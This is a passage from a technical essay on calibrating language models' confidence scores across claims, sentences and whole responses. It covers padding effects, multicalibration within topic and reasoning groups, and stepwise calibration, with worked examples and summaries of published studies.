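| GPT-4o | 0.792 | 0.532 | 0.31 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.686 | 0.411 | 0.15 |

Far more sentences are correct than we would expect if errors in claims were independent, so errors seem to cluster in the same sentences. The comparison is rough, because sentences with only one or two claims also raise the share of correct sentences. The graded claims and sentences also don't cover quite the same content, because Bouchard and colleagues dropped subjective claims before grading but kept every sentence.

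Some of the clustering probably reflects differences between topics. Suppose half of a model's biographies are about famous people, with claims true 90% of the time, and half are about obscure people, with claims true 50% of the time. Within each group, errors are independent. Overall, 70% of claims are true, so if the model scores every claim 0.7, the claims are calibrated. But the product of the scores for a five-claim sentence is 0.7⁵, or 0.17, which is much lower than the share of such sentences that are wholly true, (0.9⁵ + 0.5⁵)/2, or 0.31. If the model instead scores claims about famous people 0.9 and claims about obscure people 0.5, the product is right for both groups.

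One error can also cause another. Amit and colleagues found that when 15% of the earlier units in an answer were wrong, the next was right only about half the time. To test whether earlier errors cause later ones, rather than both resulting from difficulty, they used a task in which a model replaces each letter of a DNA sequence with its fixed partner (A with T, C with G), so the right letter never depends on earlier ones. They edited the earlier part of a model's own answer and had it write the next letter again. Making right letters wrong lowered the chance of a correct next letter by 0.23 on average, while correcting wrong ones raised it by 0.12. Their edits put random errors in random places, and real errors may not follow that pattern. Still, both results suggest that multiplying the claims' scores will usually give too low a score for a whole sentence or response, provided that the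 claims' own scores are calibrated there.

### Passing a score down to the parts

Splitting a sentence into claims causes the opposite problem. Suppose a sentence has a calibrated score of 0.64, and a program splits it into two independent, equally likely claims and gives each the same score. Each claim is true 80% of the time, since 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so each score is underconfident by 0.16. The sentence's score and the split are both correct, but the program has used the probability that both claims are true as the probability of each one.

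If 64% of sentences are true and each joins two equally likely claims, the truth rate of each claim can be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.82 when independence isn't assumed. It is 0.64 if the two claims are always true or false together. It is 0.82 if they are never both false, because each is then false in half of the 36% of sentences that are wrong. A claim can't be true less often than the sentence that contains it, so a calibrated sentence score is never too high on average for the claims that inherit it, but it may be too low by an unknown amount.

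Inheritance works better if a response's score predicts what share of its claims are true. Suppose responses scored 0.7 have, on average, 70% of their claims true. If every claim inherits its response's score, the claims scored 0.7 are calibrated under the per-response average, which is that same 70%. The pooled rate may differ if longer responses are more or less accurate than shorter ones. As a control, Amit and colleagues copy a whole answer's score to each of its units, so the scores contain no information about single units.

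A developer who wants to assign a response's score to its individual claims has to know whether the score estimates the probability that the whole response is correct or the fraction of it that is correct. These can differ widely: for ten independent claims that are each true 95% of the time, the probability that all are correct is about 0.60, while the expected fraction correct is 0.95.

### Why averaging the scores is not enough

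Many evaluations of long answers label each response with its share of true claims and score it with the mean of the claims' scores. This avoids the problem of joint truth, because if two claims are each true 80% of the time, the expected share of true claims is 0.8 in every row of the first table, whether or not their errors coincide. However, calibrated claims do not always yield calibrated averages.

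Suppose a model writes responses of three kinds, each with two claims.

| Share of responses | Scores of the two claims | Truth rates of the two claims | Mean score | Expected share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.3 and 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| One quarter | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| One quarter | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Half of the claims scored 0.2 come from mixed responses, where they are true 30% of the time. The other half come in pairs, where they are true 10% of the time, so the pooled truth rate is 20%. Claims scored 0.8 are split the same way. They are true 90% of the time in mixed responses and 70% of the time in pairs, which averages to 80%. The claims are therefore perfectly calibrated, but the mean score differs from the expected share of true claims by 0.1 in every kind of response.

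This happens because a claim's truth rate depends on the score of the claim beside it. Response length isn't the cause, since every response has two claims. The pooled test mixes claims with different neighbours, so their errors cancel, but averaging within responses separates those claims again. The mean would be calibrated if each claim's truth rate matched its score even among responses with the same full set of scores. The product of the scores can fail for the same reason. If the claims within each response are independent, pairs in which each claim scores 0.8 are both true 49% of the time, not 64% as the product implies.

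Errors can also cancel within a response. Suppose every response has one claim scored 0.6 and one scored 0.9, with truth rates of 0.7 and 0.8. Each claim's score is off by 0.1, but the mean score and the expected share of true claims are both 0.75. The responses are calibrated even though the claims are not, so calibration at one level doesn't imply calibration at the other.

### Padding

Adding claims can change the verdict without changing any score. Suppose a model gives ten claims a score of 0.8 and seven are true, so the scores are overconfident by 0.1. The extractor then adds five trivially true claims, such as "She was a person" and "Leeds is a place", which also have a score of 0.8. Now 12 of the 15 claims are true, so the full set is calibrated at 0.8 even though the original ten claims are as overconfident as before.

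In general, if t of n claims with score z are true and the scores are overconfident, the number of trivially true claims needed to hide the gap is

k = (zn − t)/(1 − z).

If seven of ten claims scored 0.8 are true, adding k = (8 − 7)/0.2 = 5 trivial true claims at the same score makes the group calibrated. If the scorer gave the trivial claims a score of 1 instead, they would form a separate group, and a reliability curve would still show the gap at 0.8. But the ECE would fall from 0.10 to about 0.07, because the overconfident claims would make up only two-thirds of the list.

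Splitting a false claim has the reverse effect. Suppose eight of ten claims scored 0.8 are true. One of the false claims is that a chemist won a prize in Vienna in 1931, but she never won it. If the extractor splits this into three claims, about the prize, the city and the year, and marks all three false, eight of twelve claims are true. If all three inherit the score of 0.8, a calibrated system looks overconfident by 0.13, even though it has made no new mistake.

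Trivial claims are common in generated text, and their scores can differ from those of other claims. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* found that scores based on agreement among samples were, on average, lowest in the middle of responses. The paper's explanation is that responses tend to open and close with general remarks, such as that someone is famous, which recur from sample to sample. Reasoning models also produce extra claims. Abbasli and colleagues report that extracting claims from all of DeepSeek-R1's output yields many intermediate steps, and that averaging their scores with the final answer's dilutes the latter. They recommend extracting claims only from the final answer.

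### What the experiments compare

Several experiments report calibration for more than one unit, but few change only the unit. A difference in calibration between claims and responses could come from the unit, from a new way of computing scores, or from recalibration, which adjusts scores using a mapping fitted on other data.

| Comparison | Same outputs at both units | Same way of scoring | Recalibration |
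|---|---|---|---|
| Amit and colleagues: single entries and lines | yes | yes | yes |
| *Atomic Calibration*: claim scores and their averages | yes | yes | no |
| *Atomic Calibration*: claim scores and whole-response scores | yes | no | no |
| Bouchard and colleagues: claims and sentences | yes, but without subjective claims | for some methods | no |
| Abbasli and colleagues: claims and responses | not always | no | for some methods |

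### Exact labels at two sizes

Amit and colleagues call their benchmark of exactly labelled tasks SALT. Its main analysis covers six tasks, with 1,748 problems and almost 55,000 atoms, their term for the smallest units. The models multiply matrices in two ways, predict the output of computer code, deduce the truth values of logical variables, translate DNA letters, and list words of a given kind from a passage. In a matrix, an atom is a single entry and a line is a row. A unit counts as right only if it matches the expected text in the same position.

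They tested more than 50 models and used the same formulas to score atoms and lines from the same outputs. Most of these formulas combine the probabilities of the tokens in the atom or line, for example by taking their mean or adding their logarithms.

Scores separated right from wrong much better for lines than for atoms. This advantage was clear in a paired test over models, with comparisons pooled across responses (p = 7.5 × 10⁻⁹). When right atoms were compared only with wrong atoms from the same response, many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. The scores for right and wrong atoms overlapped heavily.

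Amit and colleagues don't claim to fully explain the difference. It was small for DNA and larger for word lists, which suggests that it depends on the task. They consider the rule about position as one factor. If a model skips the second word of a list but gets all the others right, every later word counts as wrong because it is in the wrong place, even though the model may have good reason to be confident in it. Length may also contribute. The best score for ranking was the sum of the log-probabilities, which falls as a unit gets longer. Longer lines have more chances to contain an error, so this score could rank lines fairly well just by reflecting their length.

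Calibration changed much less. On average, ECE was slightly lower for atoms than for lines (p = 3 × 10⁻⁶), but the difference was significant in only two of the six tasks.

Recalibration may explain much of this stability. Many of the scores are not probabilities, so Amit and colleagues mapped them to numbers between 0 and 1, separately for each model, task and prompt style. They tried several mappings and reported the best one for each measure. For ECE the best was binning, which sorts scores into bins and replaces each score with the truth rate of its bin in a training set. Binning can correct an error of almost any size, at either level.

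Suppose a model's scores are about 0.90 for atoms and 0.85 for lines, but only 60% of atoms and 20% of lines are right. Before recalibration, the gaps between score and accuracy are 0.30 and 0.65. Binning replaces the scores with about 0.6 and 0.2, and both gaps nearly disappear on new answers to the same task. Anyone who looked only at the recalibrated scores would conclude that the choice of unit had hardly mattered. In these experiments, binning reduced discrimination, as measured by AUROC.

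In SALT, the ECE of the raw mean token probability for atoms rose from roughly 0.2 near the start of an answer to above 0.5 near the end. After binning, it was much lower through most of the answer. But Amit and colleagues don't compare the raw errors of atoms and lines, so they don't test whether recalibration accounts for the stability. It may not account for all of it, since their reported ECE still varied with accuracy from model to model. The slight advantage they found for atoms could also arise because there are fewer lines than atoms, so chance affects the estimated truth rates of lines more. The result therefore supports the claim that scores can be about equally well calibrated at both levels after fitting, but not the stronger claim that a calibrated atom score gives a calibrated line score.

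### The same claim scores, averaged

*Atomic Calibration* does not recalibrate its scores, partly to avoid hiding differences between scoring methods. Its main experiments used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of prompts, one each for biographies, answers to questions on 38 topics, and descriptions of things users had asked chatbots about. GPT-4o extracted the claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google Search.

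The researchers scored each claim in five ways. For two of them, they measured the claim's agreement with 20 further samples from the same model. For the other three, they asked the model whether its own claim was true or false, with or without context, or had it rate the claim from 0 to 10. For whole responses, they averaged the claims' scores and compared the result with the share of claims that were true. This gives 45 comparisons in which only the grouping changes, while the outputs, scores and labels stay the same.

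ECE was higher for claims than for responses in 41 of the 45 cases, but the size of the difference varied greatly. When Qwen2 7B judged its own claims without context on the chatbot topics, ECE was 18.7% for claims and 5.3% for responses. When it rated the same claims from 0 to 10, ECE was lower for claims (8.2%) than for responses (9.1%).

We would expect the usual pattern if some claims in a response are overconfident and others underconfident, because their errors would partly cancel in the average. Averaging doesn't always help, as the example with 0.2 and 0.8 proves, and the 41 cases also involve a change from pooled to per-response weights. A low response-level error here means that the mean score predicts the share of true claims, but we can infer little from it about whether a response is free of errors.

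The Brier score also fell, from 17.8% to 3.3% for one of the agreement scores on Llama 3 8B's biographies. This drop is harder to interpret, because averages vary less than single labels. For calibrated claims scored 0.8, the Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. For responses with ten such claims and independent errors, the squared difference between 0.8 and the share of true claims averages 0.016. The Brier score can therefore drop tenfold even when the scores are perfectly calibrated at both levels.

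Averaging also hid differences between scoring methods. The five scores generally correlated more strongly across responses than across claims. Two methods may both rate one biography as more reliable than another, but rate different sentences in it as doubtful.

*Atomic Calibration* also concludes that scoring claims first improves calibration for whole responses. On Llama 3 8B's biographies, asking whether the whole response was true gave an ECE of 45.1%, while asking about each claim separately and averaging the results gave 27.2%. The two methods differ in the question asked as well as the unit scored, but the label in both cases was the share of true claims. A model may be right to doubt that a long biography is entirely correct and still do badly against that label.

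The choice of scoring method can matter more than the unit. For Llama 3 8B's biographies, ECE over claims was 10.0% when the agreement score was the share of samples that supported a claim, and 37.4% when the score left out samples that didn't mention the claim. Averaging the first score over responses changed its ECE much less, from 10.0% to 5.6%. An experiment that changes both the unit and the scoring method therefore can't show that the unit caused an improvement.

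### Sentences against claims

Bouchard and colleagues compared sentences and claims on the biographies and on a new set of 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. For each question they took one response and ten further samples. Their simplest method scores each sentence or claim by the average probability, as estimated by a separate model, that a sample implies or at least doesn't contradict it. Because this method works for both sentences and claims, it comes closest in the study to a clean comparison.

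The method separated true from false better for claims than for sentences in all ten combinations of model and question set. For Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, its best version had an AUROC of 0.794 for claims and 0.678 for sentences. For GPT-4o, the scores were 0.724 and 0.652. However, the best version could use different measures of agreement for claims and sentences, and the claims and sentences also differ in subjective content.

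In SALT, the larger unit did better, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. A sentence containing five facts is very different from a row of a matrix, and the scores come from agreement between samples in one study and mostly from token probabilities in the other. Together, the studies don't support a rule that smaller units make scores more or less informative.

Another of Bouchard and colleagues' methods often gave the opposite result, with sentences doing better than claims. It turns each unit into a question, asks the model that question several times and measures whether the answers agree, so changing the unit can change what the method measures. Sentences did better for all five models on biographies, and in seven of ten cases over both question sets. To explain this, the researchers use the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor. The question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?"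 has several right answers, because she was also a comedian and a writer, so varied answers don't indicate an error. A sentence that lists all her professions gives a question with one complete answer. The researchers also asked two questions per sentence but only one per claim.

Most claim scores had an ECE above 0.1. Sentence scores were generally worse, though three claim-only methods did much worse still, with an ECE consistently above 0.6. The higher error for sentences fits the problem with conjunctions, since a score that suits one fact may be far too high for five facts together, but the study doesn't isolate that cause.

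Bouchard and colleagues also tested ways of combining the units' scores into one score for the response. The mean correlated best overall with the response's average grade. Geometric means and rank-weighted averages did better in roughly a fifth of cases, while using the minimum lowered the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. This test favours the mean because partial accuracy raises an average grade. It doesn't show that the mean best predicts whether every claim is true, and they note that the minimum may suit uses where any unsupported claim matters. A high correlation also doesn't imply that the scores are calibrated.

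### When everything changes at once

Abbasli and colleagues propose a claim-level method and compare it with methods that score the whole response. They split a response into claims, score each claim by agreement among samples, by checking the claim, or by a weighted mixture of the two, and then recalibrate the scores. They say this reduces ECE on factual questions, but their results are mixed.

| ECE | Claim-level method | Plain response-level score | Response-level score after temperature scaling |
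|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.006 | 0.090 | 0.096 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trivia | 0.126 | 0.310 | 0.044 |
| Mistral 7B, trivia | 0.123 | 0.044 | 0.042 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trivia | 0.200 | 0.046 | 0.045 |
| GPT-4o, common misconceptions | 0.412 | 0.277 | 0.118 |

Temperature scaling divides a model's raw outputs by a constant fitted on other data. The reported results for the claim-level method cover five models on two sets of questions. The method had a lower ECE than the simplest response-level score in three of these ten cases: GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 on trivia, and DeepSeek-R1 on the questions about misconceptions.

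The success with GPT-4o can't be credited to splitting alone, because the scoring method also differs between the columns and between two rows for that model. On trivia, its claim scores came entirely from agreement among samples, the mixture that had worked best on held-out questions. On misconceptions, they came entirely from the check, the default when no tuning was available. The trivia answers also contained few claims, so there was less to gain from splitting them than from splitting a biography.

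Abbasli and colleagues attribute the poor result on misconceptions to false claims that GPT-4o states fluently and confidently. Splitting doesn't help with these. If a response repeats a popular myth in four sentences, the extractor produces several false claims, and a model that treats the myth as true will give them all high scores.

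## What is held fixed besides the score

Truth-rate calibration holds nothing fixed except the score. A model that repeats popular myths with high confidence can therefore pass a test that pools many kinds of question, if its other claims with the same scores are true more often than those scores imply. Stricter conditions hold something else fixed as well.

### A ladder of conditions

Write C for whatever is held fixed, such as the topic of a claim. Scores are calibrated given C if

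P(T = 1 | S = z, C = c) = z, for every combination of z and c that occurs.

Different choices of C form a ladder, with the least demanding condition at the bottom. The table starts there.

| Held fixed besides the score | What the condition requires of claims scored 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% of them are true |
| The topic | 80% are true within each topic |
| The prompt | 80% are true among those the model makes in reply to any one prompt |
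| The prompt and the earlier claims in the response | 80% are true among those that follow any one opening |
| All available information | 80% are true among those for which the scorer had exactly the same evidence |

Calibration given C implies calibration given the score alone, and the proof takes one line:

P(T = 1 | S = z) = Σ_c P(C = c | S = z) × P(T = 1 | S = z, C = c) = Σ_c P(C = c | S = z) × z = z.

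The first step splits the claims scored z by C, and the last step uses the fact that the shares add up to 1. The same argument shows that each rung implies the one below it, provided that the prompt determines the topic.

The converse is false, because scores can be calibrated over a mix of topics without being calibrated on each one. In the earlier example, claims scored 0.8 were true 90% of the time for films and 60% for surgery, and a two-to-one mix was perfectly calibrated. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran et al., 2024) gives a similar example with questions about the capitals of US states and requests for citations to theorems in functional analysis. A model can be underconfident about the capitals and overconfident about the citations while its scores are calibrated over both together.

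Even within one topic, scores that are too high for some answers may offset scores that are too low for others. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, corrected the scores of answers by Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, separately for each topic. Among new answers about computer security with scores between 0.7 and 0.8, the mean score was 0.761 and 74.7% were right. They then divided these answers by whether the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers. Where it had, 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest, although the mean scores were almost the same (0.756 and 0.764). Both rates are rough because the groups were small (the percentages imply 34 answers in the first, and the second had 53), and the researchers picked this topic as an illustration.

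Whether such hidden errors matter depends on what the reader does with the scores. Grünwald (2016), in *Safe Probability*, ranks predictions by the uses for which they are reliable. Predictions that give the correct probability given everything the forecaster has seen rank highest, calibrated predictions rank lower, and predictions that are right only on average rank near the bottom. He thinks good weather forecasters are unlikely to reach the highest rank, which would require the correct probability of rain for each exact pattern of pressure and temperature readings, and that they don't need to reach it in practice. Ignoring a piece of information is safe, in his sense, if the reader's losses don't depend on it.

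Suppose 200 film claims and 100 surgery claims are all scored 0.8 and have the truth rates above. The scores predict 60 false claims, which is the actual number (20 about films and 40 about surgery). If every false claim costs the same, the scores therefore predict the total cost correctly. But if a false film claim costs $1 and a false surgery claim costs $10, the scores predict a total cost of $240, and the actual cost is $420.

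### Group calibration and multicalibration

Group calibration requires the truth rate to match the score within each of several named groups. If no claim belongs to two groups, one can split the data by group and calibrate each part separately, as Liu and Wu (2024) point out in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*. But the same claim can be about medicine, contain a number and answer an ambiguous question. *Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, is group calibration for groups that may overlap.

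Detommaso and colleagues measure the error in a group g by its average squared gap between score and truth rate:

gap²(g) = Σ_z P(S = z | g) × (z − P(T = 1 | S = z, g))².

Scores are multicalibrated to within a tolerance α if, for every group g, P(g) × gap²(g) is below α, where P(g) is the group's share of all claims.

1. Round every score to a grid, such as hundredths.
2. For each combination of a group and a score, multiply its share of all claims by the squared gap between the score and the truth rate.
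3. Take the combination with the largest product and move the score of its claims to their truth rate, rounded to the grid.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every group is within the tolerance.

Suppose a model gives a score of 0.7 to 400 claims, 100 of each of four kinds. The groups are "all claims", "medical claims" and "claims with a number".

| Kind of claim | Truth rate | Score at the start | After the first correction | After the second |
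|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, with a number | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Medical, without a number | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Other, with a number | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Other, without a number | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

At the start, the claims as a whole are calibrated. Medical claims have a truth rate of 0.5, which gives a product of 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. Claims with a number have a truth rate of 0.6, which gives a product of 0.005. The algorithm therefore moves the medical claims to 0.5. The claims as a whole are then no longer calibrated, because those still at 0.7 are true 90% of the time, so the next correction moves those to 0.9. Claims with a number are still overconfident by 0.1 at both scores, but their product is only 0.005, so with a tolerance of 0.01 the algorithm stops here.

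Apart from rounding, each correction lowers the mean squared error of the scores by the product for the combination it corrects. In the example, both corrections lower it by 0.02. The error can't fall below zero, so the process has to end, and Detommaso and colleagues cite a proof that it takes fewer than 4/α² rounds.

The tolerance protects large groups better than small ones. If α is 0.01, a group with half of the claims can have an average squared gap between score and truth rate of almost 0.02, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 0.14. For a group with 1% of the claims, the limit is 1, which is no restriction because the squared gap can't exceed 1.

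### The first results on language models

Detommaso and colleagues applied multicalibration to four models with at most 13 billion parameters, on six sets of questions, using P(True) as the initial score. To form groups, they either clustered similar prompts or had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerned mathematics. They modified the algorithm because the original estimates many truth rates from very few examples. Their version pools all scores above or below a cutoff, fits a curve instead of a constant shift, and stops when the error on held-out data no longer falls.

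The table gives the average squared gap within some of the 16 topics of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The groups used for fitting came from the yes-or-no questions, so the exam's topics were a separate check.

| Topic | Before correction | One curve for all answers | Binning without groups | Original multicalibration algorithm | Modified algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 0.178 | 0.021 | 0.070 | 0.075 | 0.019 |
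| Law | 0.126 | 0.010 | 0.048 | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| Medicine | 0.062 | 0.007 | 0.055 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| Security | 0.149 | 0.038 | 0.033 | 0.085 | 0.024 |
| Religion | 0.089 | 0.068 | 0.033 | 0.081 | 0.064 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.026 | 0.032 | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.030 |

The modified algorithm had the smallest gap of any method in ten of the 16 topics. But most of the improvement didn't require groups. A single curve fitted to all answers did almost as well in law and medicine. The modified algorithm beat that curve in every topic, usually by a small margin. The original algorithm overfitted. Its mean squared error on MMLU was 0.252, compared with 0.230 for plain binning and 0.225 for the modified version.

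### Where later studies found hidden errors

Liu and Wu extended multicalibration from whole answers to single claims. They split generated biographies into claims and grouped the claims by attributes of the person described, such as sex. Standard calibration methods did well over all the claims but left larger errors within the groups. Methods that used the groups reduced these errors and also improved calibration over all the claims.

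Other studies have found that calibration differs between groups in ways an evaluator could easily overlook. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports an average ECE of 4.6% for a Llama 3 model in English and 23.1% in other languages, so an English benchmark would be a poor guide to the model's calibration for users who write in another language. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (2024) shows that a model can be calibrated on average over several types of user and miscalibrated for each one, because they ask about different things. It proposes calibrating within groups of question-and-answer pairs.

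The number of right answers to a question also affects calibration. Wang and Ni (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, tested 15 ways of scoring confidence on 12,000 factual questions. As the number of right answers rose, models were right more often but their scores fell, because the scoring treated different right answers as disagreement. The effect was stronger in larger models, which can give more of the right answers. In a set that mixes questions with few and many right answers, low-scoring answers can therefore be true more often than high-scoring ones.

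Difficulty also affects calibration. In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones.

Fedorova and colleagues formed groups from the model's written reasoning. They had a language model answer questions about each piece of reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, revised an earlier statement or checked a step independently. They then ran the multicalibration algorithm with topic groups, reasoning groups or both, and measured the mean squared error on new answers.

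| Benchmark | Topic groups | Reasoning groups | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.127 | 0.113 | 0.112 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.163 | 0.141 | 0.139 |
| TriviaQA | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.163 |
| PopQA | 0.114 | 0.125 | 0.109 |

Adding reasoning groups to topic groups lowered the error by between 4.5% and 15.0%, while calibration within topics stayed about the same. On three benchmarks, reasoning groups alone did better than topic groups alone. They also made scores better calibrated within topics than a correction without groups did, even though the algorithm had no information about topics. This is probably because, in many topics, scores were too high for answers with openly uncertain reasoning and too low for other answers.

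Adding groups doesn't guarantee a lower error. Fedorova and colleagues prove that additional groups can help the algorithm only if they offer a better correction at some step or expose an error that remains at the end. Even then, they may not help, because the algorithm takes the largest correction available at each step, and an extra group can lead it to a worse sequence of corrections.

### If every group counts

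Only a system that knows every answer could be calibrated within every possible group of claims. If a system gives some false claims a score of 0.8, those claims form a group in which none is true, so calibration within that group requires a score of 0. By the same reasoning, every true claim must have a score of 1.

*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that dividing the claims with each score into finer bins never lowers the measured calibration error and usually raises it. At the limit of one claim per bin, the calibration error equals the mean squared error. For claims scored 0.8 of which 80% are true, the error is zero if they share one bin and 0.16 if each has its own.

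Multicalibration avoids this limit by restricting the groups. Detommaso and colleagues require that the scorer can tell which groups a claim belongs to when scoring it. This rules out a group containing only the false claims, unless the scorer already knows which claims are false. If the groups include every combination of evidence that the scorer can distinguish, each score must equal the probability of truth given that evidence. This is the strictest requirement in the series, and it allows a score of 0.8 when the evidence leaves it uncertain whether the claim is true.

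However, the evidence can't include too much. Detommaso and colleagues note that fixing the prompt and the response may also fix the label, which makes the "probability" of a correct response 0 or 1. For example, "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false every time a model writes it. Such a claim can have a probability between 0 and 1 only if one treats the facts as random, as Kalai and Vempala do, or averages over other claims that the scorer can't distinguish from it.

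The same problem arises when only the prompt is held fixed. At temperature zero, a model that answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital gives that answer every time. The truth rate given that prompt is 0, so a calibrated score has to be 0. For a prompt it always answers correctly, the score has to be 1. At a higher temperature, the model might answer "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" otherwise. A score of 0.7 for both answers is calibrated given the prompt, but it doesn't help a reader choose between them.

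Grouping questions in a way that depends on the outcome can also make scores that are calibrated overall look miscalibrated. If an evaluator calls a question hard because the model got it wrong, scores on hard questions will be too high and scores on easy ones too low. Evaluators should therefore judge difficulty by something other than the answers being tested, such as the type of task.

### Claims that build on earlier ones

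Suppose a biography first says that a chemist studied in Vienna and then names her supervisor there. The first claim is true with probability 0.8. The second is true with probability 0.9 if the first is true and 0.1 if it isn't. Over all such biographies, the second claim is true with probability

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

"Given the earlier claims" can mean given their wording, which makes the right score 0.74, or given that they are true, which makes it 0.9. The lower score is right for someone who hasn't checked whether she studied in Vienna, and the higher one for someone who has confirmed it. A score of 0.9 would look overconfident by 0.16 in a test that pools biographies with true and false first claims, while 0.74 would look underconfident by the same amount if the test included only biographies whose first claim is true.

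A score of 0.9 is more useful than 0.74 for calculating the probability that both claims are true. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.9 gives the correct probability, 0.72, whereas multiplying 0.8 by 0.74 gives 0.59.

Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, use scores of this conditional kind to look for responses without any false claims. They call the scores s₁, s₂ and so on *stepwise calibrated* if

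P(claim i is true | the prompt, s₁, …, s_i, all earlier claims true) = s_i.

The product of the scores is then the probability that the whole response is true, provided that a second condition also holds. Given the prompt and the earlier scores, the new score must carry no further information about whether the earlier claims are true. (Their formal version also covers whether the response ends at that point.) For two claims, leaving out the prompt, the argument is

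P(both true | s₁, s₂) = P(first true | s₁, s₂) × P(second true | s₁, s₂, first true) = s₁ × s₂.

Stepwise calibration gives the second factor directly. For the first factor, it gives only P(first true | s₁) = s₁, so we need the independence condition to drop s₂ from the conditioning.

Without that condition, the product can be wrong. In the following example of 100 responses, the first claim always scores 0.8 and is true in 80 responses, and the second claim's score is stepwise calibrated.

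| Second score | Responses | First claim true | Product of the scores | Actual probability that both are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 45 | 0.72 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 35 | 0.40 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 |

Emmenegger and colleagues find the independence condition plausible, but it could easily fail in ordinary text. If the named supervisor never worked in Vienna, a scorer that detects the mismatch may lower the second score, and the same mismatch is also evidence against the first claim.

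If both conditions held, one could keep only responses whose product is at least 0.9, and at least 90% of those kept would be free of errors. Emmenegger and colleagues say that calibration this strong is generally impossible to achieve. Their method instead sets the cutoff using labelled responses to other prompts, and its guarantee holds on average over prompts, with no particular prompt or topic held fixed.

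Stepwise calibration also takes many responses to test, because a claim counts only if every claim before it is true. If each claim is true 90% of the time given that the earlier ones are, only 39% of responses can be used to test the tenth claim.

### Two calibrated scores for the same claims

Another score can also be held fixed. Foster and Hart study how one forecaster can improve on another, and give an example with ten events and two forecasters. Here is their example with the events treated as claims and the forecasters as scoring methods.

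| Claim | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True? | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Method A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Method B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Both methods are perfectly calibrated. One of the five claims that A scores 0.2 is true, as are four of the five it scores 0.8, and B's scores also match their truth rates. But none of the three claims that A scores 0.2 and B scores 0.5 is true, while all three that A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.5 are. Neither method is calibrated on these *joint bins*, which group claims by both scores. A reader who knew the truth rate of every joint bin would judge all ten claims correctly, whereas A and B have mean squared errors of 0.16 and 0.15.

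A developer who separately recalibrates the probability of "True" and the agreement among samples may have two calibrated scores but still lose most of the information they provide together. Foster and Hart's remedy is to calibrate one method separately for each value of the other. They use *calibeating* to mean beating a reference forecaster by at least that forecaster's calibration error. *Complete calibeating*, the version that uses joint bins, also makes the new forecasts calibrated.

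### How much to hold fixed

Calibration within topics protects readers who care more about errors in some topics than in others. It also still holds when the mix of topics changes, as long as the truth rates within each topic stay the same. It partly settles which truth rate applies to a claim that belongs to several groups. In the worked example, among claims scored 0.7, the truth rate was 0.5 for medical claims and 0.6 for claims with a number. If the scores were multicalibrated, every listed group would have the same truth rate at a given score.

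A score that gives each claim its topic's truth rate meets the condition, but like a single constant score, it doesn't separate true claims from false ones within a topic.

Holding more fixed requires more labelled data. With 50 topics and ten score bands, there are 500 truth rates to estimate, and 100 claims for each would mean 50,000 labels, even if the claims were spread evenly. Also splitting the claims across 20 languages would raise this to a million. Fewer labels would leave more sampling error in each rate.

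Multicalibration is less demanding because it doesn't require calibration for every combination of properties. Twenty yes-or-no properties define about a million combinations, but only 40 groups if each group consists of the claims that have, or lack, one property. However, scores can be calibrated in these groups and still be wrong for the combinations. Suppose claims scored 0.7 are true 90% of the time if they are medical and contain a number, or are non-medical and contain none, and 50% of the time otherwise. If the four combinations are equally common, the truth rate is 0.7 for medical claims, for non-medical claims, for claims with a number and for claims without one. The scores are calibrated in all four groups but off by 0.2 for each combination.

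Someone therefore has to choose which groups to include. Fedorova and colleagues distinguish groups in which users need reliable scores, such as medical questions, from groups included only because they expose errors. Choosing the first kind depends on who will use the scores and how much a mistake would harm them. Candidates for the second kind can be tested on held-out answers. In both cases, the labelled answers have to resemble those the system will later score. When Fedorova and colleagues applied corrections from one benchmark to another, each correction worked best on the benchmark that supplied its labels, although those that used reasoning groups transferred fairly well.

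## What a truth rate says about a single claim

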